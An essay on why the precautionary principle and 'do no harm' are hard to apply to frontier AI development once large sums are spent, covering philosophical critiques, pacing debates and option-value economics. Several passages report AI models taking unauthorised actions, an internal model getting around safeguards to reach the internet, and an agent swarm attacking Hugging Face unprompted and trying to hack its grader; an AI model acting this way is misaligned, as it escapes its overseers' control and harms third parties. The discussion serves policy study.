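# Why the precautionary principle is hard to apply to frontier AI development after large investment

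## The precautionary principle, "do no harm" and frontier AI

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares had begun trading only eleven days earlier, after a sale that raised $81 billion. No accident had prompted the delay, and no agreement required Anthropic's rivals to wait too.

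Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious or irreversible harm. Governments first wrote the principle into environmental agreements, and it has more recently been applied to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that train them. The harms at issue include cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over the models. The companies have already spent or promised hundreds of billions of dollars, and both the precautionary principle and "do no harm", an older and simpler rule from medicine, have proved hard to apply to them.

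### Do no harm

The phrase "first, do no harm" is not in the Hippocratic Oath, though many people think it is, as Longo and Armitage (2025) point out in *Primum succurrere; first hasten to help*. The nearest ancient wording is in the first book of the *Epidemics*, another Hippocratic work, which gives physicians two aims in treating disease, to do good or to do no harm. Some five centuries later, Galen admitted that he had at first thought this advice too obvious for Hippocrates. He changed his mind after watching other physicians bleed patients and prescribe wine at the wrong moment, as if they were throwing dice.

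The version that puts avoiding harm first is modern. *Medical Maxims*, a short notice from 1874, credits it to the French physician Chomel, who held that a physician should aim first to avoid harm and second to try to do good. That order suited the medicine of the time. Longo and Armitage think many treatments then, perhaps most, left patients worse off.

Ethicists now call the duty to do no harm "nonmaleficence". Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made it a separate principle in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), whereas the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from the same year, treated it as part of the duty to benefit people. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* quotes their reason, which is that our duties not to injure others are "more stringent than our duties to benefit others". On that view, a company that injures one person cannot make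 up for it by doing an equal amount of good for someone else.

Even if the duty to avoid harm is more stringent, it is not absolute. *Teaching seven principles for public health ethics* gives the example of a ban on smoking in public places, which may harm individual smokers but prevents greater harm to others. The trade-off is starker in clinical practice. Longo and Armitage observe that a physician can be certain of doing no harm only by doing nothing, and that most of their own lymphoma patients would die untreated. Critics objected to MOPP, a drug combination for Hodgkin lymphoma, because about 5% of long-term survivors developed acute leukaemia. The oncologist Vincent DeVita replied that it was better to die of leukaemia tomorrow than of Hodgkin's disease today. Physicians also accept more toxicity when they hope for a cure than when they can only relieve symptoms. *General Practitioners'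 responses to global climate change* (2012) also interprets "do no harm" as a call for humility, which means considering the risks, the benefits and who bears each before taking an irreversible step.

Several things make that weighing possible in medicine. The patient who runs the risk also stands to gain, and can refuse treatment. The untreated disease provides a baseline, and trials provide frequencies such as the 5%. The weighing is much harder for a frontier AI company, because the victims of a cyberattack would mostly be people who never agreed to the risk, and no trial has produced a rate for the worst outcomes. The Belmont Report also noted that, in research on people, avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and doing so can expose someone to risk. AI developers face a similar difficulty because they find out what a model can do partly by building it.

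### Three versions of the precautionary principle

Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under its Principle 15, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is the usual example of the weak form of the precautionary principle, which permits precaution before harm is proven. Principle 15 leaves much open, including how plausible the threat must be and which measures count as cost-effective.

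"Do no harm" guides a person's own conduct, whereas Principle 15 guides governments, which mostly regulate the conduct of others. Principle 15 is also a rule about evidence, and it matters when nobody knows how likely a harm is. If a physician knows how often a drug causes leukaemia, the choice to prescribe it is still hard, but the precautionary principle adds little.

The Wingspread statement, which scientists, lawyers, officials and environmental campaigners drew up at a meeting in Wisconsin in January 1998, goes further than Rio. They dropped Rio's requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible, along with its reference to cost. Where an activity threatens health or the environment, they wanted precautionary measures even if science had not fully established cause and effect, and they wanted the activity's proponent, rather than the public, to bear the burden of proof. This is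 the strong form of the principle, which requires precaution or makes the developer prove safety first. It resembles "first, do no harm" but can require more. An oncologist has to show that a treatment is likely to do the patient more good than harm, but does not have to show that it is safe. Even so, the Wingspread participants did not prescribe an automatic ban. They called for an open and democratic process and an examination of the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing.

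The European Commission's Communication of February 2000 is the most practical of the three texts. Officials should begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. If they decide to act, the measure should be proportionate to their chosen level of protection and consistent with measures in similar cases. They should compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. The measure is provisional, and they must review it as new data arrive. The Commission did not ask for zero risk. It left the burden of proof to be decided case by case but noted that manufacturers of drugs and pesticides already have to show their products are safe before selling them. This is close to how physicians weigh risk against benefit, except that a public authority decides for people who have not individually consented.

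The differences are clearer in the case of a company about to train a model that might help amateurs make a biological weapon. Under "do no harm", the company would ask whether its own act was likely to injure people and whether the expected benefits could justify that. Under Rio, a government could not dismiss a proposed delay merely because the danger was unproven. On a strict reading of Wingspread, the company would have to show in advance that the model would give no such help, which would be difficult because nobody can test a model before it exists. Under the Commission's approach, the government might order a limited delay, require the company to test its existing models, and review the delay when the results came in.

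### How companies make a frontier model, and where precaution could act

Companies order chips and data centres long before they know what the resulting models will be able to do. A government could intervene at this early stage by limiting construction or the sale of chips, but it would have very little evidence about any particular model.

Pretraining comes next. This is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that it can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips (The Decoder, *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*). Pretraining produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Precaution at this point means a check before the run starts. Amodei has proposed a law that would require companies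 to assess risks before training and let regulators block training or internal use that they judged unacceptably dangerous (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

Developers then train the model further. People score its answers, and the model practises tasks in simulated environments that reward success. A company can pause part of this stage. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused some of its training environments after Claude took unauthorised actions. It used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed-off computer systems meant to contain a model.

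AI companies use their models internally before releasing them, so precautions that apply only at release would miss harm that can begin during internal use. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Internal use is also where recursive self-improvement would start, with AI systems building more capable successors, which in turn build theirs. Amodei does not think systems can do this without human intervention yet, but expects they might soon. His proposed law would keep a significantly more capable model out of research on its successors for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day restriction, with an exception for safety and security work.

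Release comes last, after internal tests and outside audits. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still restrict it or switch it off, but it cannot recall the weights once it has published them. Publishing them is irreversible in that nobody can undo the harm or the investment, except perhaps at great cost.

Some arrangements apply at all these stages. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published statement of which capabilities require which safeguards before it trains or releases a model. Anthropic's policy once required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's safety controls. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company has since removed that clause. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has nearly the same access as an AI company's employees and could in principle see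 a danger well before release.

A company knows least about a model before pretraining, when it could drop the project most cheaply, and knows most just before release, when it has spent nearly all the money. This problem is less severe than it would be for a dam, because the company can reuse the chips and buildings to train another model or serve existing customers.

### Money already spent and money already promised

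Sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. Committed cost is money not yet spent that a contract or loan obliges the company to pay whether or not it continues. For example, a hypothetical company has spent $6 billion on a data centre that it cannot resell, and is locked into a three-year contract to rent chips for $3 billion. It needs another $1 billion for electricity and staff to train a model, which it expects to bring in $12 billion.

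Suppose a company expects a $10 billion AI project to return $12 billion. It has already spent $6 billion and must pay another $3 billion even if it stops. Finishing requires only $1 billion more, so it is worth $11 billion more than stopping. Before the company had spent or committed any money, the project was worth only $2 billion. If the expected harm to the public is $5 billion, an adviser who counted that harm in full would have been right to tell the company not to begin, and would be right to tell it to finish now. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but the company now has more to lose by stopping.

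The managers do make a mistake if the estimate of harm rises to $15 billion and they carry on so as not to waste the data centre. Finishing would then do $4 billion more harm than good, and the $6 billion is gone whether or not they finish. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it.

Committed costs are also the same whether the company finishes or stops, so they don't affect the comparison between the two, but the company still has to pay them. During a year's pause, the hypothetical company would owe about $1 billion in rent, with no income from the new model to cover it. Even a clearly worthwhile pause could bankrupt the company unless the chip owner agreed to new terms or another customer took over the contract.

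The opposing argument is based on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A company can still train a model after waiting for a test result, but it cannot undo publishing the weights. Building a data centre is also hard to reverse, so option value can be a reason to wait before investing and, later, before release.

### Pause, pacing and abandonment

A pause stops a stated activity, such as training or release, with the intention of resuming it. Pacing slows the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Abandonment ends the activity permanently. In the example above, abandonment costs the company all $12 billion of expected revenue, while a short pause may only delay it. An argument that no company could afford to abandon its models therefore does little to show that none could afford a pause.

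A precautionary measure must also specify which activity it restricts. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announces the delay but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two positions are compatible because Anthropic paused one stage of work on one model. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Her view is close to the Commission's idea of a provisional measure, whose length depends on the evidence that emerges.

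### Four possible sources of difficulty

The difficulty may lie in the principle itself. Delay can also do harm, by holding back a medical advance or letting a less careful developer take the lead, and none of the three texts specifies how much evidence is enough. A company with no rivals and no money at stake would still face that problem.

The difficulty may instead come from the investment itself. The remaining cost of finishing looks small next to what has already been spent, contract payments still fall due during a pause, and managers may not want to admit a loss. A developer with no competitors would face these pressures too.

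Competition could keep even a company that had spent very little from taking precautions. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A developer that waits alone may lose its lead without making anyone much safer.

The remaining possibility is that the institutions needed to apply the principle don't exist. Someone needs both the information to see a danger and the authority to order a delay. A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did. Amodei himself thinks voluntary commitments are not enough, because a single developer that ignored them could put the public at risk even if most others complied.

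## Philosophical arguments about what the principle requires of AI developers

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson offered a way to look for difficulties in the precautionary principle itself. He argued that every version has three parts, which Turner and Hartzell (2004) describe in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. The damage condition names a harm that an activity might cause. The knowledge condition sets how much evidence is needed of a link between the activity and the harm. The remedy is what someone should do when an activity meets both conditions, which can range from a ban to research on alternatives.

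### How the verdict changes with the wording

A company cannot apply the principle until someone has chosen all three parts. The table shows four possible choices for a company about to train a new frontier model.

| Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm to health | A bare possibility | Do not train | It may not train, and nobody should have trained the models already in use |
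| Serious or irreversible harm | Some preliminary evidence | Test existing models first | It waits for the results, perhaps for weeks or months |
| Catastrophe | A bare possibility | Do not train | It may not train, whatever its tests show |
| Catastrophe | An established causal link | Do not train | It may train, because nobody has yet established the link |

The two versions of the principle about catastrophe involve the same harm and the same remedy, but they lead to opposite conclusions about what the company should do because one requires more evidence. Two people can therefore agree that AI might cause a catastrophe and that stopping would prevent it, and still disagree about whether the company should stop.

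Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, tried to apply the principle to AI in early 2025. It thought AI clearly met the damage condition, since many experts fear very serious harm, but doubted that AI met the knowledge condition, since the experts disagree so much. More evidence came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets, and that they also tried to hack the system that graded them. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. It is enough evidence if the knowledge condition requires only preliminary evidence that developers can lose control of a model, but far too little if the condition requires an established link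 to catastrophe.

Manson used the name "catastrophe principle" for the version of the precautionary principle that requires action on a bare possibility of catastrophe, and he thought it indefensible. He compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in the Christian God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. Critics of Pascal reply that God might instead punish people who believe in order to avoid punishment. The same objection applies to AI. If a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out training a model, it is also enough to rule out not training it, because the model might have helped stop a pandemic.

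Requiring more evidence before counting something as a threat avoids this problem. But the principle exists for cases in which the science is uncertain, and Turner and Hartzell observe that it covers fewer of them as the evidence requirement rises.

The remedy that the principle requires is also unclear. Turner and Hartzell identify four meanings of "precautionary measure". A company can abstain from training a model. It can make harm less likely, for example by strengthening a sandbox, or reduce the amount of harm by giving only a few customers access. It can also set money aside in advance to repair damage. The Wingspread statement doesn't specify which of these it requires or who should pay, though even abstaining has a cost. If rented chips stand idle during a delay, somebody has to decide whether the company, the chip owner or the public should pay the rent.

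### Sunstein's objection that the strong form forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong form, arguing in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that it "leads in no direction at all". As he interprets it, the strong form requires regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative. But regulation can also endanger health and safety, and so can doing nothing. If a possible danger is enough to rule out an option, the strong form rules out regulating, not regulating, and everything in between.

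The argument fits frontier AI well because people claim that both developing it and delaying it could cause enormous harm. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly behaved as the one in July, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He also believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, people will die because of delay. A company that stops may also leave the lead to a less careful firm or an authoritarian state. The strong form of the principle therefore forbids the company both to train its next model and to refrain from training it.

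Sunstein also argues that so many people think the strong form gives guidance because they look at only some of the risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how unlikely some of them are, believe that nature is benign, and overlook the side effects of regulation. They also dislike losing something more than they like gaining its equivalent, a bias called loss aversion. Before a company releases a model, loss aversion favours precaution, because the possible harm looks like a loss and the possible cures are only gains. Once millions of people use the model, the same bias works against precaution, because withdrawing the model would be a loss.

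Defenders of the principle think Sunstein criticized a weak version of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents Alan Randall's reply that Sunstein makes two hidden assumptions. The first is that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, but most versions apply only to severe dangers. The second is that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Past cases count against this, because regulators who waited for proof often allowed far more harm than early action would have caused.

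The assumption of equal risks is harder to reject for AI than for asbestos, because some people expect AI to cure most major diseases. But the risks may still be very unequal for a short delay, even if they are closer to equal for permanent abandonment. A six-month delay in finding a cure would harm patients and kill some of them, but the cure would still arrive, whereas humanity would not recover from extinction.

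Sunstein accepts precaution against the worst outcomes and has proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for those to which nobody can assign a probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to AI and concludes that it would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. Sunstein's objection therefore defeats a rule against all risks but leaves room for a narrower rule about catastrophes. The narrower rule can still be hard to apply if delay might also lead to catastrophe, as people who fear an authoritarian lead in AI believe.

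### Peterson's incoherence argument

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, the philosopher Martin Peterson (2006) argues that no version of the principle, including the narrower one, is a reasonable rule for decisions that may have fatal outcomes. Stewart (2024) explains and extends Peterson's proof in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, and gives slowing AI research as an example of a decision under severe uncertainty.

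Peterson's first proof starts from a version of the principle under which a decision-maker should choose whichever of two acts is less likely to be fatal, and should treat them as equally good if they are equally likely to be fatal. He then adds a condition that is hard to deny, that an act is better if a bad outcome is less likely, other things being equal.

Suppose a company has two plans for a model, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. Plan A has a 30% chance of producing a major new drug and a 69% chance of producing only a slightly better chatbot. Plan B reverses those two figures. Peterson's version of the principle treats the plans as equally good because the chance of catastrophe is the same, but Plan B is obviously better, and no consistent rule can rank the plans both ways.

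Stewart concedes that a defender of the principle might drop the clause about ties. The company would then compare the chances of catastrophe first, and compare benefits only when those chances were equal. But Peterson has a second proof that doesn't use the clause. It relies on an Archimedean condition, which in general means that no outcome is so bad that better chances of something good could never make up for it. Many people think human extinction is that bad. In *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, Boyer (2017) rejects the condition because some outcomes have no common measure, and thinks Peterson's treatment of uncertainty is too narrow. Stewart replies with more general proofs that allow for outcomes nobody can compare and likelihoods nobody can rank.

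A company could escape the second proof by insisting that avoiding catastrophe always comes first. It would then have to give up any number of new drugs to lower the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9999%, which few people would accept. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* notes that most defenders avoid this absolute priority by allowing some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, and argues that these trade-offs cause other problems. Peterson's argument makes it hard to defend a rule that considers only the chance of catastrophe, but it does not show that AI developers should take fewer precautions.

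Peterson still sees a use for the principle as a guide to what decision-makers should believe. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, his version includes a preference for false alarms over missed dangers and a requirement to consider all expert views. Under this version, if a company tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and gets an ambiguous result, it should treat the result as a warning. Critics object that people who always discount reassuring evidence will end up with distorted beliefs. The usual reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, is that scientists seek the truth, while regulators mainly need to avoid harm.

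### Gardiner's conditions for planning around the worst case

Stephen Gardiner's defence starts from maximin, a rule that tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option will turn out to be worth either 7 or 6, and another either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is better than 5, even though it means giving up the chance of 15. That would be absurd if the 5 were very unlikely. Gardiner therefore borrowed four conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable when all of them hold:

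1. Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. People pay a small, certain premium to avoid ruin and don't much mind giving up the chance to save that money.

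Frontier AI meets the condition about likelihoods, at least for the worst outcomes. Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that some AI technologies involve deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody can calculate the probability or impact of harm. There is more disagreement about whether the outcomes are realistic. The philosopher David Resnik would call a threat plausible if scientific arguments support it, including arguments from analogy or precedent, even if nobody can say how probable it is. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face makes a larger loss of control realistic, but doesn't show that it is likely.

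Training easily meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, since its worst outcome might be extinction. But stopping must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a company acting alone can't guarantee one. If it stops and a rival continues, the rival's model may still cause the catastrophe. The worst outcome is then the same whether the company stops or not, so maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, gives it no reason to stop. Maximin can still support a general halt by a government or group of governments able to stop every developer.

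The hardest condition to meet is that the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum. Amodei plainly cares a great deal about curing disease, as do people who are ill. If the condition requires indifference to such gains, frontier AI development does not meet it. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead thinks the condition holds when some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On his reading, someone could care deeply about curing cancer and still meet the condition if they would not risk extinction to do it.

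How much people care about gains above the minimum will also depend on what they stand to gain. In a similar argument about climate change, the philosopher Simon Caney objects that nearly all the benefits of running the risk go to the people who take it, not to those who would suffer the harm. An AI company's investors receive its profits, but most victims of a large cyberattack would own no shares in it, so the investors have much more reason to care about gains above the minimum.

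Money already spent or promised strengthens their reasons. In the earlier $10 billion example, once the company has built the data centre and signed the chip contract, the guaranteed minimum falls from zero to a loss of $3 billion, and the gain above that minimum grows from $2 billion to $11 billion. This makes Gardiner's condition much harder for the company to meet.

A short delay makes the condition easier to meet because it gives up very little, but it doesn't guarantee much protection against the worst outcome. A permanent halt by every developer would offer more protection, but would mean giving up the cures that many people care about most. Maximin works best when one option, like insurance, is safe and requires little sacrifice, and frontier AI may not offer such an option.

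In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a less extreme rule that gives more weight to a policy's worse outcomes but still gives some weight to the better ones. Applied to AI, her rule would count delayed cures as a drawback of precaution, but they would not cancel out the risk of catastrophe. Someone still has to decide how much extra weight the worst outcomes deserve.

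### Steel's tests of consistency and cost

Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, tries to avoid both paralysis and triviality. Sunstein thinks the weak form is trivial because everyone already accepts that a lack of absolute proof is no reason for inaction. Steel replies that the weak form limits which decision rules people may use. For example, cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities. When nobody has them, a regulator under the weak form can't insist on the analysis and then do nothing because it is incomplete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people have often used a lack of proof as a reason not to regulate, so the weak form rules out an argument that people actually make.

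Steel turns the weak form into a specific instruction by starting with a safety target. Decision-makers define harm as failure to meet the target, then choose the lowest standard of evidence that does not make the principle contradict itself. Their precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. It is efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

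Suppose the goal is to prevent any AI system from killing a large number of people, whoever builds it. If a bare possibility of harm is enough evidence, the principle requires a company to stop, but also to continue, because a less careful rival might cause the deaths if it stopped. That fails the consistency test, so decision-makers have to require stronger evidence, which might include a credible explanation of how the harm would happen and at least one smaller incident of the same kind. The attack on Hugging Face could then justify extra checks before the next training run.

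The danger from delay has to meet the same standard, and how serious it is depends on the length of the delay. If leading American models are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, as Amodei estimates, a six-week delay would not erase that lead, but a two-year halt by one company might. The short delay could therefore pass the consistency test even if the long one failed. A delay that risks little is still not necessarily the right precaution, since six weeks might be too short to make the model any safer.

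Under Steel's efficiency test, past investment can change which precaution a company should choose, but it doesn't make the threat any less serious. Before the company has ordered any chips, the cheapest precaution may be to wait to order them. Once it has signed the contract, the cheapest may be to use the chips to serve existing customers while it tests the next model.

### Positions for and against precaution in AI

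Several writers think precaution is the wrong starting point for AI policy. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argue in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that precaution would slow useful innovation, and that governments should generally let new products onto the market and deal with specific problems. Adam Thierer has long defended a similar default, which he calls "permissionless innovation". Bronwyn Howell argues more narrowly in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024) that rules based on the principle are not well suited to large language models, and she prefers rules for particular applications.

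Dealing with problems as they appear works well when someone can repair the damage, but is much less convincing when the harm is irreversible. Howell's proposal has another gap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so a rule for a medical or financial application would not have covered them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience over relying on limits on who can build powerful models. They want society to become better at absorbing harm and recovering from it, for example through stronger computer security. Better defences would help no matter which company or country built a dangerous model, so the proposal avoids the problem that a single developer can't guarantee anyone's safety. But it depends on people still being able to recover from the harm.

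Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are more worried about waiting. Their paper *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a high standard of evidence can delay action on real risks, and that early regulation should aim to produce better evidence. Randall similarly thinks that precautionary measures in general need less evidence to justify them if they are likely to teach people more about the threat.

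Amodei's case for pacing depends on the same idea. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models behave badly in ways researchers can study. He believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, and used it for safety work, they could greatly reduce the risk.

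Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping altogether: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. The danger from authoritarian states is a reason for one company not to stop alone, but it does not apply to a halt that those states also joined. The benefits weigh more against abandoning AI permanently than against pausing for a year or two. His case against a long pause therefore rests mostly on his belief that AI can be made safe without one, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

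Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks slowing down is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog too thick to see the edge, when the driver needs to stop. After reading the details of Anthropic's plan, including the 14-day restriction on new models, he decided that 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison than 50. He calculates that even if the point of no return is six Claude generations away, waiting 14 days each time would gain only 84 days.

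Häggström compares an AI developer to a driver heading toward an edge, who benefits from slowing down only if it lets him see the edge in time. Amodei thinks slowing down would let developers see the danger in time because they could study their models, whereas Häggström's driver learns nothing by going more slowly. The comparison also leaves out other developers. If they continue, stopping may not protect the one that stops, and some critics of pauses add that progress stored up during a halt could lead to a sudden jump afterwards. Häggström answers on moral grounds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He therefore supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

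That duty is hard to reject if the company is on course to destroy the world, since even a short delay would then be worth a great deal. Amodei denies that it is. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, whereas Häggström thinks Amodei's plan is likely to end in human extinction. The argument about speed is mostly about how likely that outcome is, and nobody knows how to measure that probability.

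### The burden of proof before and after release

When nobody can show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Even the weak form of the precautionary principle shifts this burden slightly. *Gain-of-Function Research* points out that the weak form would not necessarily rule out experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. It would not necessarily rule out training a risky model either. The strong form shifts the burden much further, onto the developer.

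A developer who bears the burden of proof has to show safety only up to some threshold, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which calls it a common misconception that the developer must prove safety beyond all doubt. Drug companies already have to meet such a threshold. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri would divide the burden. Regulators would provide some evidence that an activity might cause serious or irreversible harm, and the developer would provide information about the activity to get approval. Putting some of the burden on developers gives them a reason to look for problems, whereas a company may prefer not to know about problems if the law treats its product as safe until someone proves otherwise.

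Who bears the burden of proof also depends on the status quo. Before a company trains a model, the status quo is a world without it, so it seems natural to ask the company to justify training it. Once hospitals, businesses and millions of other users rely on the model, withdrawing it becomes the change that needs justifying, and the company can ask its critics to prove that the model is harmful. A company that expected this would have a reason to release its models quickly.

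A year of public use without serious harm provides some evidence that a model is safe, which an untrained model lacks. Withdrawing the model would also hurt its users. These are good reasons to require stronger evidence of danger before withdrawing a model than before delaying its successor. But they don't excuse the company from providing evidence, because it still knows more about the model than anyone else does. Drug companies, similarly, have to keep monitoring a drug after it goes on sale, since trials can't reveal every effect.

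The money spent on a model is not evidence that the model is safe. A good record for one model is also only weak evidence about a more capable successor, which may be able to do things the earlier one could not. The developer would therefore have to meet the burden of proof again for each major advance, even if it had already built the data centre and signed the contracts for the next model.

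## Economic models of precaution when money has already been spent

Under Steel's efficiency test, past investment can change which precaution is cheapest. Economists have modelled how large this effect can be and when it is rational to let it influence a decision. The simplest models have one decision-maker and no rivals, so any difficulty in them comes from risk, money and time rather than competition.

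### Option value and the two irreversibilities

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that cost-benefit analysis approves too many irreversible projects if it ignores what people may learn later. Suppose a landowner could clear a forest today for a gain of 60. The forest is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 to later generations, an average of 50, so clearing it looks better. But if the landowner waits a year, they will learn the forest's true value and can still clear it for a gain of 55. They would then keep the forest if it was worth 100 and clear it if it was worth nothing, so waiting is worth 77.5 on average, compared with 60 for clearing it today.

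This benefit of waiting is called option value. It exists only if the forest can't be restored and the landowner will learn something during the year. The landowner doesn't have to dislike risk, since the example compares only averages.

Money spent on precaution can be hard to recover. A power company that installs equipment to cut its emissions can't get its money back if climate change turns out milder than people feared. Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that such sunk investment is a reason to do less at first. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy* (2000) weighs the sunk costs of a regulation against its "sunk benefits", the lasting damage it avoids. His *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) includes both in one model of when to adopt a policy. Irreversible damage is a reason to act early, while irreversible costs are a reason to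 wait. Theory alone can't determine which is stronger, because that depends on how large each is and how uncertain people are about them.

Some precautions in AI also require spending that can't be recovered. A company that cancels a chip order may have to pay a penalty that it can't get back if its next model turns out to be harmless. A short delay to training commits much less money, because the company can end it as soon as the test results are good enough.

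Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich examined in 2003 whether people should take more precautions now if they expect to learn more later. Option value suggests they should, but people who expect better information also expect to respond better once they have it, so they may need less protection now. In an earlier model by Gollier, Treich and Bruno Jullien, harm grows with the total use of a product over time, and people can cut back later if the news is bad. Under a standard assumption about preferences, the prospect of better information justifies using less now only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, is below 1. Economists usually put it at 1 or more. The case for early precaution is stronger when people can't cut back later, as when a company has published a model's weights.

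### A worked example

The earlier $10 billion example showed that sunk and committed costs can change a decision even when the expected harm stays the same. They can also change how much risk a decision-maker should accept. In another invented example, a company can build a data centre for 100 and then spend 20 to train a model that would earn 130. The model might also cause harm of 3,000 to the public. The data centre has no other use, and the decision-maker compares expected gains and losses, counting everyone's equally.

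Before the company starts building, the project offers a profit of 10, so it is worth doing only if the chance of harm is below 0.33% (10 divided by 3,000). Once the company has spent the 100, finishing would bring in 110, so it is worth finishing if the chance of harm is below 3.67% (110 divided by 3,000). The tolerated risk rises elevenfold without any error in reasoning.

Now suppose the chance of harm is 3%. The project was worth minus 80 at the outset, so the company should never have started it. But the company has built the data centre. It can now finish the project, abandon it, or pause for a test that costs 15 and reveals for certain whether the model is harmful. The table compares the value of each choice to society with its value to a company that would have to pay for only 200 of the harm.

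| Choice after spending the 100 | Value to society | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 20 | 104 |
| Pause, and finish only if the model is safe | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Abandon the project | 0 | 0 |

For society, finishing immediately brings in 110 but causes an expected harm of 90, for a net gain of 20. Pausing leaves a 97% chance of gaining 110, which is worth 106.7 on average, or 91.7 after subtracting the 15 that the test costs. Pausing is therefore by far the best choice for society. For the firm, the expected harm is only 6, so it prefers to finish immediately. Its managers may also be attached to what they have spent, but the example doesn't rely on that.

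Liability could change the firm's decision. At these figures, the firm would pause if it had to bear more than 610 of the harm, or about a fifth. This threshold matters because a company can't pay more than it owns.

If the chance of harm were 5%, finishing immediately would be worth minus 40, so abandoning the project would be better. Pausing would be better than either, with a value of 89.5. People who argued only about whether to finish or abandon the project would miss the best option in both cases.

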